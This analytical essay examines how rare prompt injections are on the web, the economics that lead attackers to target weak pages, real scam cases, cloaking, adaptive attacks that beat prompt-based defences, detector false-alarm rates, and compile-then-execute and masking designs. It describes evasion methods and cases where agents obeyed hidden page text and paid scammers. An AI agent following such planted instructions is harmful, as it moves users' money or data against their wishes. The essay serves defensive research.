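Villa and Tan's 15 remaining cases, where no structural cue comes before something other than a link, were on at most 0.26% of the pages they sampled. Suppose that Prismata stops every attack on other pages and that an attack on one of these weak pages works half the time. Both figures are invented. If *q* is the share of hostile posts that land on weak pages, then

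average attack success rate = *q* × 0.5

An attacker who posts at random has a *q* of 0.0026, so about one attack in 770 succeeds. If the attacker posts only on weak pages, *q* is 1 and half the attacks succeed, even though the defence and the web pages are the same. The rarity of weak pages (0.26%) protects people only against attackers who post at random.

Finding weak pages is probably cheap. An attacker checking pages at random would need to check about 385 to find one, which would cost less than $4, assuming one cent per page. Sites build pages from templates, so one weak page on a marketplace may lead to thousands more. An attacker needs only a few, and there would be about 5.6 million if the 0.26% rate held across the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive. The real number could be very different because the sample came from popular sites.

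To be useful to an attacker, a weak page must also have a button the attacker wants clicked and get visits from agents, like the threads that research agents retrieved repeatedly. Nobody has counted the pages that meet all three conditions. An attacker can tell from the page itself whether it is weak and has such a button, but has to guess whether agents visit it. A low share of weak pages still helps defenders because they have fewer pages to repair.

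### What are attackers doing already?

Some attackers already try to avoid detection. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes twelve live cases in detail, as well as the scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which the company first reported in December 2025. The advertisement's author labelled the injections in the page's code as numbered layers. Each layer carries much the same message in a different form, so a filter has to catch all of them. One layer adds its text only after a delay, when a scanner may already have finished reading the page. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case where this kind of attack fooled a working advertisement checker.

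Other attackers try to bring agents to their pages. Zscaler found a scam site posing as the documentation for a programming tool. Its owner had packed the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when developers or their agents searched for the tool. Hidden text presented a $3 licence key as the solution to an error. Zscaler tested the page in a sandbox with no real money, using an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit. Four of the 26 models it tried in the agent made the payment.

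A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake when it appeared alone. Mascellino reasonably concluded that the results depend heavily on the model and on what else it has read.

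There is no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory paid for the licence key. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requests. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes financial losses to the campaigns, but Zscaler's own post reports none.

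Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low prices may be deliberate, because payments of $1 to $5 are unlikely to set off fraud alerts or exceed an agent's spending limit. If he is right, the scammers have already adapted to a common safeguard.

These reports are good evidence of attackers' methods but not of how common the attacks are, because security companies pick striking cases, and sometimes the same ones. For example, Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site designed to make agents buy running shoes. Zscaler linked that site and nine similar ones to a single GitHub account.

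### When does an attack pay?

Google expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits. Injections used to be difficult to write, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. More capable agents make better targets, and attackers can now use agents of their own to cut costs. A simple model shows what this could do to the hostile rate. Someone who wants money posts hostile text when

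*V* × *s* × *g* > *c*

*V* is the number of agent visits before somebody removes the text, *s* is the share of visits in which the attack succeeds, *g* is the gain from each success, and *c* is the cost of the post. The cost includes finding the page, opening an account and perhaps losing it. The attacker breaks even when *V* equals *c* / (*s* × *g*).

Zscaler's scam provides rough values. The price was $3, and 15% of the models paid. Suppose that one visiting agent in 100 is able to pay without asking its user. Each visit is then worth about half a cent to the scammer. If it costs $60 to prepare and promote a page, the page needs 12,000 visits to break even. (The one in 100 and the $60 are invented.)

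A small hypothetical web has 101,010 pages where outsiders can post. Ten pages get 10,000 agent visits each, 1,000 get 100 each, and 100,000 get one each.

| Situation | Visits needed to break even | Pages worth attacking | Share of pages | Share of agent visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Agent visits double | 12,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 33% |
| Visits double and the cost falls to 40 cents | 80 | 1,010 | 1% | 67% |

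At first, attackers post nothing, although the busiest pages are only a sixth short of breaking even. When agent visits double, attackers post hostile text on ten pages, and a third of all agent visits encounter it. A crawl would find that text on only one page in 10,000.

A real change would be less abrupt, because the number of visits varies smoothly from page to page, attackers have different costs, and they wouldn't find every profitable page. But writing an injection that works against current agents is mostly a one-time cost. Once the expected revenue from all pages covers it, the attacker has a reason to post on every page where the expected revenue exceeds the cost of posting. Other people can then copy the text for free, much as they have already copied the 54 templates behind 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found.

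A hostile rate near zero doesn't show how far attackers are from making a profit. The count would be the same whether they needed 10% more visits or a thousand times as many.

Better models raise the number of visits an attacker needs to break even. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, which Andrews cites, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, which roughly doubles that number. But HUMAN Security estimates that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew about 80-fold in a year. If a page's visits grew at that pace, the success rate would have to fall 80-fold to keep attacks on it as unprofitable as before. Asking users to confirm payments might achieve that for theft, but not for attacks that involve no payment.

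The model doesn't apply to people who aren't trying to make money. Pranksters and site owners annoyed by scrapers wrote most of the hostile text in Common Crawl, and they will post even if it loses them money. Their text could also hide a change in the more serious categories, so attempts to steal data should be counted separately. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were such attempts, so a hundredfold rise in them would raise the total by about 8%.

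### Why do so many possible attacks never happen?

Most internet users appear to come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that this is hard to reconcile with the assumption, common among security engineers, that an attacker will find and use the weakest point in a system. Their explanation is that a large-scale attack has to make money on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

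Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes two more obstacles. One is finding victims who are worth the effort. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, and a thief needs one success in 20 attempts, the thief must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. The other is turning access into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

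This account could explain why Khodayari and colleagues found so little hostile text even if agents were easy to fool. It also means a low count is weak evidence that agents are safe.

Some of these obstacles are lower for attacks on web agents. An attacker can test a page for structural weakness by reading its code, without relying on the kind of indirect sign that Herley describes. Cryptocurrency payments are very hard to reverse, so the scam that Zscaler found needs no money mules. One review can reach thousands of agents at no extra cost, which makes it what Herley calls a scalable attack, meaning that its costs grow much more slowly than the number of victims.

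*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that attacks needing separate work for each victim are profitable only if value is visible and concentrated in a few people. Online shops make both conditions easy to meet, since a best-seller list shows everyone which pages get the most attention.

Language models may also make the separate work much cheaper. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that attackers could soon afford to look for flaws in programs with only a few hundred users, and to tailor an attack to each victim. If the same holds for web agents, an attacker could have a model study 10,000 obscure shops and write a different review for each. Herley's argument depends on this work being expensive.

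Attacks that reach many people are easy to notice. According to Herley, they also attract both defenders and rival attackers. If a hostile review of a best-selling kettle started costing people money, the shop would probably delete it and agent developers would respond. The hostile rate might therefore jump and then fall, and a monthly crawl could miss much of the episode.

### Is hostile text becoming more common?

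The most direct evidence of a trend is the 32% rise in malicious injections that Google found over three months. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google gives no counts, and a small rise, such as from 25 to 33, could easily be chance. If the detections were independent, Google would have needed about 90 detections in November for a 32% rise to be clearly more than chance. It would have needed more if a few people had written many of the injections.

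Khodayari and colleagues instead checked older copies of the pages where they had found injections. Of the copies from a year earlier, 66% already contained the injected text. This does not necessarily mean that the number of hostile pages grew by about half in a year (100 is about 52% more than 66).

That conclusion would be wrong, because the check started from pages that still had the hostile text in October 2025 and so left out every page whose owner had removed it before then. The check would give the same result for three hypothetical histories.

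| Hostile pages a year ago | Removed since | Added since | Hostile pages today | Real change | Share of today's pages that had the text a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 9,000 | +50% | 67% |
| 9,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | None | 67% |
| 12,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | −25% | 67% |

Looking back shows that about a third of the present text is new, but the growth rate also depends on how much earlier text has disappeared.

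Khodayari and colleagues found that about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared three months after the crawl, while only 7% of the affected pages had gained their injected text in the three months before it. These figures don't show that hostile text disappears much faster than it appears, because the 7% also covers pages with injections in response headers, which a site's owner may set once and forget.

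Measuring a trend reliably requires searching each archive afresh with the same phrases and checking rules, so that pages that later lost the text still count in the earlier month. Google repeated its scan in this way, and its 32% figure would be much more useful if it published the counts. The header and llms.txt surveys that Signals Corps published in October 2026 each cover a single archive, so they provide a baseline but don't yet show a trend.

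### Can a site show agents a different page?

A site can also keep hostile text out of the archives by cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to some visitors, such as AI agents, and another to the rest. When a browser or crawler requests a page, the server receives its network address and usually a line of text identifying the program, and it can use either to decide which version to send. Some publishers already do something similar to hinder scrapers.

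Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself, so a scammer can send it a harmless page and send other visitors a hostile one. Searching more archived pages wouldn't reveal the hostile version, because the archive wouldn't contain it.

Andrews found indirect evidence that sites can change their pages for AI bots. In her scan of response headers sent to Common Crawl's crawler, 139 sites included a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. These sites had completed the first step, classifying the visitor, but the headers don't show whether any of them changed the page. Other sites may classify visitors without reporting it in a header.

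The 136 also suggest that the problem is limited. A careless scammer who sends hostile text to every AI bot would probably send it to Common Crawl too, where a search could find it. The archive would miss a more careful scammer who sends the text only to agents that can spend money, and not to crawlers.

Cloaking is mainly available to people who run their own sites. Eve can't cloak a review on an honest shop, because the shop decides which visitors receive it. If a shop's archived reviews differ from what Alice's agent reads, moderation and late-loading scripts are more likely causes.

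Researchers can look for cloaking by requesting the same page as a crawler, an ordinary browser and an agent, and comparing the results. Andrews advises companies to check important sites using an agent's identifying text. But honest sites also vary their prices, languages and advertisements, so most differences will be innocent. A careful scammer may also check the visitor's network address or behavior, so the most convincing test would use the real agent.

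### How do defences hold up when attackers keep trying?

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. This resembles measuring risk from injections already on the web, since in both cases the attacker wrote the text without knowing about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against people and programs that could adapt their attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers out of a model.

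Their automated attacks work by trial and error. A program proposes several texts, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, then keeps and revises the most promising. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Against adaptive attackers, the rate was above 90% for most of them.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. In the team's tests, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search raised the success rate to more than 95% against both defences, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

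If the success rate rose from 1% to 95%, a page that needed 12,000 visits to break even would need only about 126. The attacker would still have to pay to search for the more effective text, but could then reuse it against everyone with the same agent.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could fail at all, and they tested each one on its own. The maker of a commercial agent can limit attempts, close suspicious accounts and combine several safeguards. The 95% therefore isn't a forecast of what Eve would achieve with one review. But the results do show that a low success rate for old attacks is poor evidence about how well new ones will do.

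Later tests on web agents look better for the defenders, though they are much smaller. No adaptive attack succeeded against Prismata in Villa and Tan's 20 tasks, and none of Seip and colleagues' ten hardest injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Neither team reports a search for attacks as large as the one in the 2025 study.

Prismata also needs a different kind of test, one that lets attackers choose the page as well as the text. Rewording a review that is off a button's critical path can't influence the action gate, so an adaptive attacker would instead look for a page with a weak layout, try to mislead the labelling model, or ask for something that fits within the user's task.

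There is a more hopeful argument for using several defences together. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers *n* defences that each fail with probability *p*, and *N* attacks that must get past all of them. If every failure is independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

If ten defences each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds is about 0.1%. If the number of attacks grew a million-fold, to five million, keeping the chance that low would take only 27 such defences.

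Combining defences helps less against attackers who learn from each attempt. If two defences each fail 2% of the time, independently of each other, an attacker who doesn't learn needs about 2,500 attempts on average to get past both at once. An attacker who can beat one defence, remember how, and then work on the other needs only about 98.

Lohn proposes detecting attackers while they are still trying. In one of his examples, 100,000 learning attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to beat. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt and, after noticing one, removes the attacker and repairs the damage, the chance that any attacker gets through undetected is below 5%.

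This works only if the defender can see the failed attempts. An attacker who practises on a private copy of an open-source agent such as Browser Use can make thousands of attempts without the defender noticing. The defences also have to fail independently. On a web agent, several of them may be language models that process the same review, so text that gets past one may well get past the others.

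## What do low base rates mean for the choice of a defence?

The maker of a web agent can try to detect hostile text or limit what any stranger's text can do. When hostile text is rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms are false. A limit works equally well whether one page in ten or one in a million is hostile, though the rarity of hostile text affects whether the limit is worth imposing.

### Why most alarms are false

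Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the problem for software that watches computers for intruders. He started with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also gives a positive result to about 10,000 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to judge the result by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the disease is.

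The same calculation works for web pages. Let *p* be the share of pages that are hostile, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of hostile pages it catches) and *f* its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless pages it flags). Of all pages, *p* × *s* are hostile and set off an alarm, and (1 − *p*) × *f* are harmless and set one off anyway, so

share of alarms that are real = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

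Khodayari and colleagues found eight hostile pages per million in Common Crawl. At that rate, a detector that catches 99% of hostile pages and flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about eight real alarms and 1,000 false ones per million pages, so about one alarm in 127 would be real.

Catching more of the hostile pages would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would be only one in 126 even with perfect sensitivity. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to one in 14. As a rough rule, half the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate equals the base rate, which here means about eight false alarms per million pages.

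Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to check them. He assumed the number of intrusions and called for someone to measure it. Counts of hostile pages begin to provide that measurement for the web, although agents may encounter hostile text at a very different rate.

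A low base rate also means that a high share of harmless pages among those a detector lets through is no evidence that the detector works. Even if it never raised an alarm, 99.9992% of the pages it let through would be harmless.

### How good are current detectors?

The following table gives the false-alarm rates of five detectors for web agents. The last column is calculated as if each detector caught every hostile page, which makes all five look better than they are.

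| Detector | What it was tested on | False-alarm rate | Real alarms at 8 hostile pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B | 7,605 steps of WebArena tasks | 0.25% | 1 in 314 |
| WebSentinel | 1,252 clean pages, emails and messages | 0.7% | 1 in 900 |
| BrowseSafe | Its own benchmark | 1.7% | 1 in 2,100 |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | The same steps as WARD-2B | 7.2% | 1 in 9,000 |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | The same steps as WARD-2B | 13.1% | 1 in 16,400 |

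The figures for WARD and its rival WebAgentGuard come from *WARD* (2026). WARD-2B is a small model that judges each page from a screenshot, the HTML and the user's task. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) picks out the parts of a page that attackers tend to use, such as pop-ups, forms and comments, and asks a language model whether each one fits the purpose of the page. WebSentinel wrongly flagged about nine of the 1,252 clean samples. DataSentinel, an older detector in the same trial, flagged all 76 clean pages from Mind2Web.

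*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) is the predecessor of the BrowseSafe++ work on Perplexity's agent. On its own benchmark, 97.8% of its detector's alarms were real. That share is far higher than one in 2,100 because about half the benchmark's pages were hostile, as the published figures imply. With the same error rates, nearly all the detector's alarms on pages drawn from Common Crawl would be false.

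Most of these tests are also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. WebSentinel flagged one of the 76 Mind2Web pages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. By the rule of three, a detector would have to check 375,000 harmless pages without a false alarm to show that it flags fewer than eight per million.

The alarms become more useful if agents meet hostile text more often than the archive suggests. Up to 29% of WARD-2B's alarms would be real if one page in 1,000 were hostile, and up to 80% would be real if one in 100 were.

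### What does a false alarm cost?

Axelsson worried that a person who has to investigate each alarm would soon stop caring. A web agent can deal with most alarms without involving anyone. BrowseSafe replaces the flagged page with a short notice of what happened, so the agent can try something else. The user loses almost nothing if the page didn't matter.

WARD-2B's results suggest that an agent can lose few tasks to false alarms. Its false-alarm rate works out to about 19 of the 7,605 steps, but the agent lost only about two of 802 tasks. With WebAgentGuard-8B, the agent lost 7.9% of the tasks to alarms. The agent in these trials used GPT-4o, an old model that may have been failing many of the tasks anyway, so a better agent could lose more tasks to false alarms.

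Long tasks are harder to protect this way. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues point out that a complex task can require dozens or hundreds of calls to the browser and other tools. If each of 100 pages has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the task is 63%. At WARD-2B's false-alarm rate, that chance is 22%.

BrowseSafe aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%, at which its detector caught 84% of the hostile pages in the benchmark. The paper suggests that a system that recovers well from interruptions could accept a rate of 5% or even 10% and catch considerably more. At 10% and the archive's base rate, the agent would lose about 12,500 harmless pages for every hostile one it avoided. That might be tolerable for an agent that can get its facts from another page, but not for one that needs a particular bank statement.

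They also suggest sending borderline pages to a slower model for a second check. If two detectors each had a 1% false-alarm rate and made independent mistakes, both would flag only one harmless page in 10,000, and about one alarm in 14 would be real. In practice, two language models will often misjudge the same unusual page. The delay matters too, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds per page in their trial, while BrowseSafe took less than one.

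A web agent could respond to an alarm without stopping the task. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in ordinary computer networks, where acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless, and proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Similarly, a web agent could keep reading after an alarm but hold back any payment or message until a slower check has finished. A false alarm would then delay the task, but the agent could still complete it.

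### Retraining a detector until it catches everything

Developers can usually make a detector catch more attacks if they accept more false alarms. One example comes from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), which uses pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls, but the address is only in the page's code, so it doesn't appear in a screenshot.

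WARD-2B barely reduced the success rate of these pop-up attacks. Against an agent that sees only screenshots, the rate fell from 92.0% with no defence to 91.5%. Against an agent that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields, it fell from 89.3% to 87.0%. The team then retrained the detector on the attack pages.

| | Screenshots only | Screenshots and page elements |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original WARD-2B | 91.5% | 87.0% |
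| Attack success, retrained | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, original | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, retrained | 38.9% | 76.7% |

The harmless pop-ups came from the same pages, with a legitimate notice in place of the attacker's. The retrained detector probably learned to flag pop-ups in general. It also flagged more than 40% of the harmless pop-ups from an older benchmark, while the original detector had flagged none of these.

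Half of a screenshot agent's alarms on pop-ups would be real only if about 28% of all the pop-ups it encountered were hostile. For the other agent, the figure is 43%. The actual share on the web is far lower, so most of the pop-ups that an agent with this detector refused would be harmless cookie banners and log-in prompts.

The fall to zero is also less impressive than it looks. The team describes no separate set of attack pages for the final test, so the detector may have recognised pages it was trained on. The comparison also used the standard versions of the attacks, and the team doesn't report how the retrained detector performed against an attacker who adapted to it.

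### Fixing the plan before reading the page

The other approach is to design the agent so that a stranger's text can't add to its list of actions. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, first released in May, that this should be the normal design for web agents. They originally called it plan-then-execute and now call it compile-and-execute.

The agent starts with the user's request and a description of the operations a site offers, such as searching for products or adding one to the basket. Before reading any page, a language model writes a short program that uses these operations. For Alice's bow tie, the program might fetch all the bow ties, sort them by rating and order the highest-rated one. Ordinary software then runs the program on the live site.

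Eve can write a review telling the agent to post Alice's card number, but the program has no step for posting a reply, and no model chooses the next action. If the task requires judgement, such as deciding whether a review is favourable, the program can pass the text to a separate model that has no tools and can only return a value. Eve may still get that model to return the wrong value, so Alice could end up with the wrong tie.

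This design depends on whether people's tasks can be planned in advance, not on how many pages are hostile. Piet and colleagues checked 860 WebArena tasks by hand and judged that all of them could be planned in advance, and that 699 (81%) needed no language model while the program was running. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, and then all six annotators reviewed the labels together.

They didn't run an agent, and they assumed that every site offers a complete and reliable set of operations, which real sites don't. For example, the 16 official operations of WebArena's forum cover only 33% of its tasks. The result for tasks is probably too favourable as well, because benchmark tasks need a clear goal that a program can check. WebArena has no email site, for instance, although email accounted for about 11% of requests to Comet's agent. Their own example of a task that can't be planned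 in advance is "read my emails and do what they ask".

### What happened when somebody built it

In November, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a working version called Baya on 581 WebArena tasks (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*). They wrote the missing operations for four sites themselves. Their comparison includes Untrusted Content Masking, Nikolić and colleagues' defence, which covers strangers' text with placeholders.

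| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browser agent | 55.1% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Browser agent that can also use the sites' operations | 66.7% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 77.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Untrusted Content Masking (GitLab only) | 75.3% | $4.01 | 469 seconds |

Baya was the slowest of the three agents tested on all four sites, but it completed the most tasks. The sites' operations explain part of the gain, since the browser agent also improved when it had them. Writing one program instead of choosing each step separately seems to explain the rest.

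No injection influenced Baya's actions in the security tests. Injections influenced the browser agent in 25.5% of cases, or 16.2% when it could use the sites' operations. However, attacks almost never achieved their final goal against any of these agents, so the tests are better evidence of how Baya's design works than of how much loss it would prevent.

Baya needed a language model at run time even less often than the hand count suggested. Only 11 of 627 programs (1.8%) called one, partly because simple text matching was enough in many others.

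Baya's protection made it somewhat less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61% of the ordinary tasks in the forum's security tests, compared with at least 92% for the browser agents. On the shopping site, a person can repeat an order by clicking "Reorder", but Baya's program had to find the old order, build a new basket and supply the address again, and it could fail at each step.

A fixed program also can't adapt to problems its writer didn't foresee. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description doesn't contain the word "tracker". An ordinary agent would then try a broader search. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) therefore recommends complete plans for standard shops and step-by-step planning for changeable sites such as GitLab. However, Baya did better on GitLab than on the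 shop, averaging 83% and 69% across three models, so the quality of the operations may matter more than the kind of site.

Someone has to build those operations and keep them up to date. If a language model builds them by exploring a live site, it may read Eve's review, and her instructions could end up inside a function that every later program relies on. Chow and colleagues avoided this by building the operations by hand, which wouldn't be practical for thousands of sites.

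### Asking questions about text the agent can't see

Untrusted Content Masking lets the agent choose its steps as it goes but hides all strangers' words from it. If the agent needs to know something about a hidden review, it asks a separate model a question and specifies the kind of answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or one item from a short list. Eve can make the answer wrong, but she can't use such a restricted answer to give the agent a new instruction.

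Nikolić and colleagues tried this on GitLab with 41 kinds of task. The agent completed most of them, but four required free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. The user could approve the exact words for those four before the agent received them, and the agent then did as well as it had without protection. This depends on the user reading carefully, which people tend to stop doing when they approve things all day.

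The main structural information masking requires is where strangers' text appears. In a security test with Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence and never with masking. When the team wrongly marked one hostile element as safe, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, close to the 8% rate when the defence was a written warning to the agent.

Estimates of the cost of masking differ widely. Nikolić and colleagues report that masking made tasks 1.05 to 1.84 times as expensive on ten websites they built for the purpose. In the trial by Chow and colleagues, the masked agent cost about 25 times as much as the ordinary browser agent. Nikolić and colleagues ran the same agent with and without masking and compared median costs, whereas Chow and colleagues compared average costs for two different agents and allowed the masked one 120 steps and the ordinary one only 30. A company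 would need to run its own agent with and without masking to find out how much masking would add to its costs.

The studies also differed in whether measurement or design came first. Piet and colleagues counted suitable tasks before there was a complete agent to test, so the count could have shown that the idea wasn't worth pursuing. Nikolić and colleagues designed the defence first and then measured how well a model could find strangers' text on three sites. Villa and Tan's page count likewise tests an assumption behind the Prismata defence.

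### Do rare attacks justify lighter protection?

At today's measured rates, the case for lighter protection is strong. Suppose a task involves reading 20 pages (an invented figure), eight pages per million are hostile, and the model follows 0.6% of hostile text, the rate for closed models in the summarising trial. The chance of following an injection during the task is

20 × 0.000008 × 0.006 ≈ 0.00000096

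or about one in a million. Baya costs 54 cents more per task than an ordinary browser agent. Even if it prevented every loss, the extra cost would pay for itself only if the average injection that an agent followed did more than $560,000 of damage. Since most known injections ask for nonsense, the average is surely far lower.

A detector is cheaper. At WARD-2B's false-alarm rate, a 20-page task produces 0.05 false alarms on average. If each one wastes ten cents' worth of the user's time (also an invented figure), false alarms cost half a cent per task, not counting the cost of running the detector.

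| Hostile pages | Share followed | Chance per task | Average loss that justifies Baya | Average loss that justifies the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per million | 0.6% | 1 in 1 million | $563,000 | $5,200 |
| 8 per million | 50% | 1 in 12,500 | $6,750 | $63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 1 in 8,300 | $4,500 | $42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 100 | $54 | $0.50 |

An agent might send a house deposit to a thief or delete a company's files, but the severity of such losses alone doesn't change the result of the calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of five cents per task, still much less than 54. The loss matters more to the person who bears it, because they can't average it over a million tasks. A spending limit helps here because it caps the loss whether or not the agent resists the injection.

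The more serious objection is that the rates in the first row aren't fixed, since weaker defences would make attacks more profitable and attract more of them. Moving from the first row to the last would raise the risk about 10,000-fold. Attackers can post new text within hours, but building reliable operations for hundreds of sites would probably take many months, so a company that waits for the hostile rate to rise before it starts building could be exposed for most of those months.

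A provider is exposed to the visits of all its users, but the cost of protection also grows with the number of tasks. If ten million users each have 50 such tasks a week, giving all 500 million tasks Baya's protection would cost an extra $270 million a week. The average loss needed to justify it would still be $563,000.

Scale matters more for one-time costs. Training a model to resist injections, or writing operations for a popular shop, costs the same for a thousand users as for ten million. Losses can also arrive in bursts, so a provider with many users may have to refund thousands of people at once, a risk that the average loss doesn't show.

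Given these numbers, it makes sense to let an agent read the news with light protection but require stronger protection before it moves money or changes a password. A company can base that choice on what the agent can do, without knowing what share of pages is hostile.

### What can base rates decide?

Base rates help set a limit on false alarms. At the archive's rate, an agent that reads 1,000 pages a week would meet a hostile one about every two and a half years. If its maker allows one needless warning per user per month, the detector may flag at most one harmless page in about 4,300, roughly a tenth of WARD-2B's false-alarm rate. Even then, the user would see nearly 30 false warnings for each real one. Users should therefore see warnings only for actions that would be hard to undo, and software should handle the other alarms.

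They can also help decide which parts of a page to cover first. Most known injections are in places that browsers never display, so an agent that reads HTML could use a simple rule to remove most of this hidden text before it reaches any model. The detector would then mainly have to check visible text, where Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues found that detectors do worse. Training examples with attacks in new positions on the page are probably more useful than examples from new sites. In their tests, BrowseSafe's score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 in the standard test and 0.935 on websites missing from its training data, but fell to 0.788 when attacks were in unfamiliar positions.

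Counts of hostile text shouldn't be the only basis for deciding which threats to defend against first, because they give a prank the same weight as a theft. Hostile text that reaches an agent with access to payments deserves attention even if few examples exist.

It is also worth measuring how often users make the same request, because this shows how much a defence can save by reusing its work. Most of Baya's 70 cents per task goes on writing and checking the program, and nearly all the programs then run without a model. If five users could share one program, the cost would fall to about 14 cents each, slightly less than that of an ordinary browser agent. Common requests on popular shops might well be repetitive enough for this, and then the expected-loss argument for lighter protection would no longer apply to them. But an error in a stored program or page label would affect every later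 task that relies on it until somebody noticed.

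## Does the reasoning hold for agents working on the open web?

A company can rely on a corpus count only if the count also holds for the pages its agent will read next month. The argument that agents in use face little exposure has four premises: a dangerous property was rare in the sample, the sample resembles the pages agents use, the property won't change much, and attackers can't concentrate on the few pages that have it. The argument can use either structural or hostile rates, but it fails at different steps for each.

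### The argument as a bound

Let *r* be the share of sampled pages with the dangerous property, and *d* the most that this share could have risen since the crawl. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any page weighs more in deployment than in the sample. A page that makes up one in a million of the sample but one in 10,000 of agents' visits has a factor of 100. Then

exposure ≤ *M* × (*r* + *d*)

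*M* depends on how well the sample matches users' visits when users choose the pages, and on how freely attackers can pick their targets when attackers choose the pages.

At most 1.7% of Villa and Tan's pages contained any of the 94 untrusted elements that had something clickable beneath them and no structural cue. If nothing has changed since, exposure is at most 17% when *M* is 10, and there is no limit when *M* is 60. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the extra weight falls on the pages with those elements. Ordinary browsing is probably far from that case, but an attacker who looks for weak pages is trying to cause it.

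For hostile text, *r* is about eight in a million. In the earlier example based on research agents, one altered discussion thread had about 580,000 times as much weight in the agents' reading as in the archive. The product of these two numbers is more than four, so the low count sets no limit on exposure.

### Which premises hold?

| Premise | Text from strangers above a button, with no cue | Hostile text |
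|---|---|---|
| It was rare in the sample | Probably, though nobody has measured the labelling errors | Only for wording close to known phrases |
| The sample resembles deployment | Plausible for public pages, untested behind logins | No |
| It is stable | Mostly, over months | No |
| Attackers can't concentrate on the exceptions | No, but defenders can look for the same pages and repair them | No, since attackers create the exceptions |

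An upper limit on exposure requires an upper limit on *r*, but a phrase search gives only a lower limit. Khodayari and colleagues found injections posted by members of the public on only 127 pages across 81 hosts, or about one page in nine million. A search that recognised more wordings could only raise that count. The structural count could be too high or too low, and people could bound the error by checking a sample of pages by hand.

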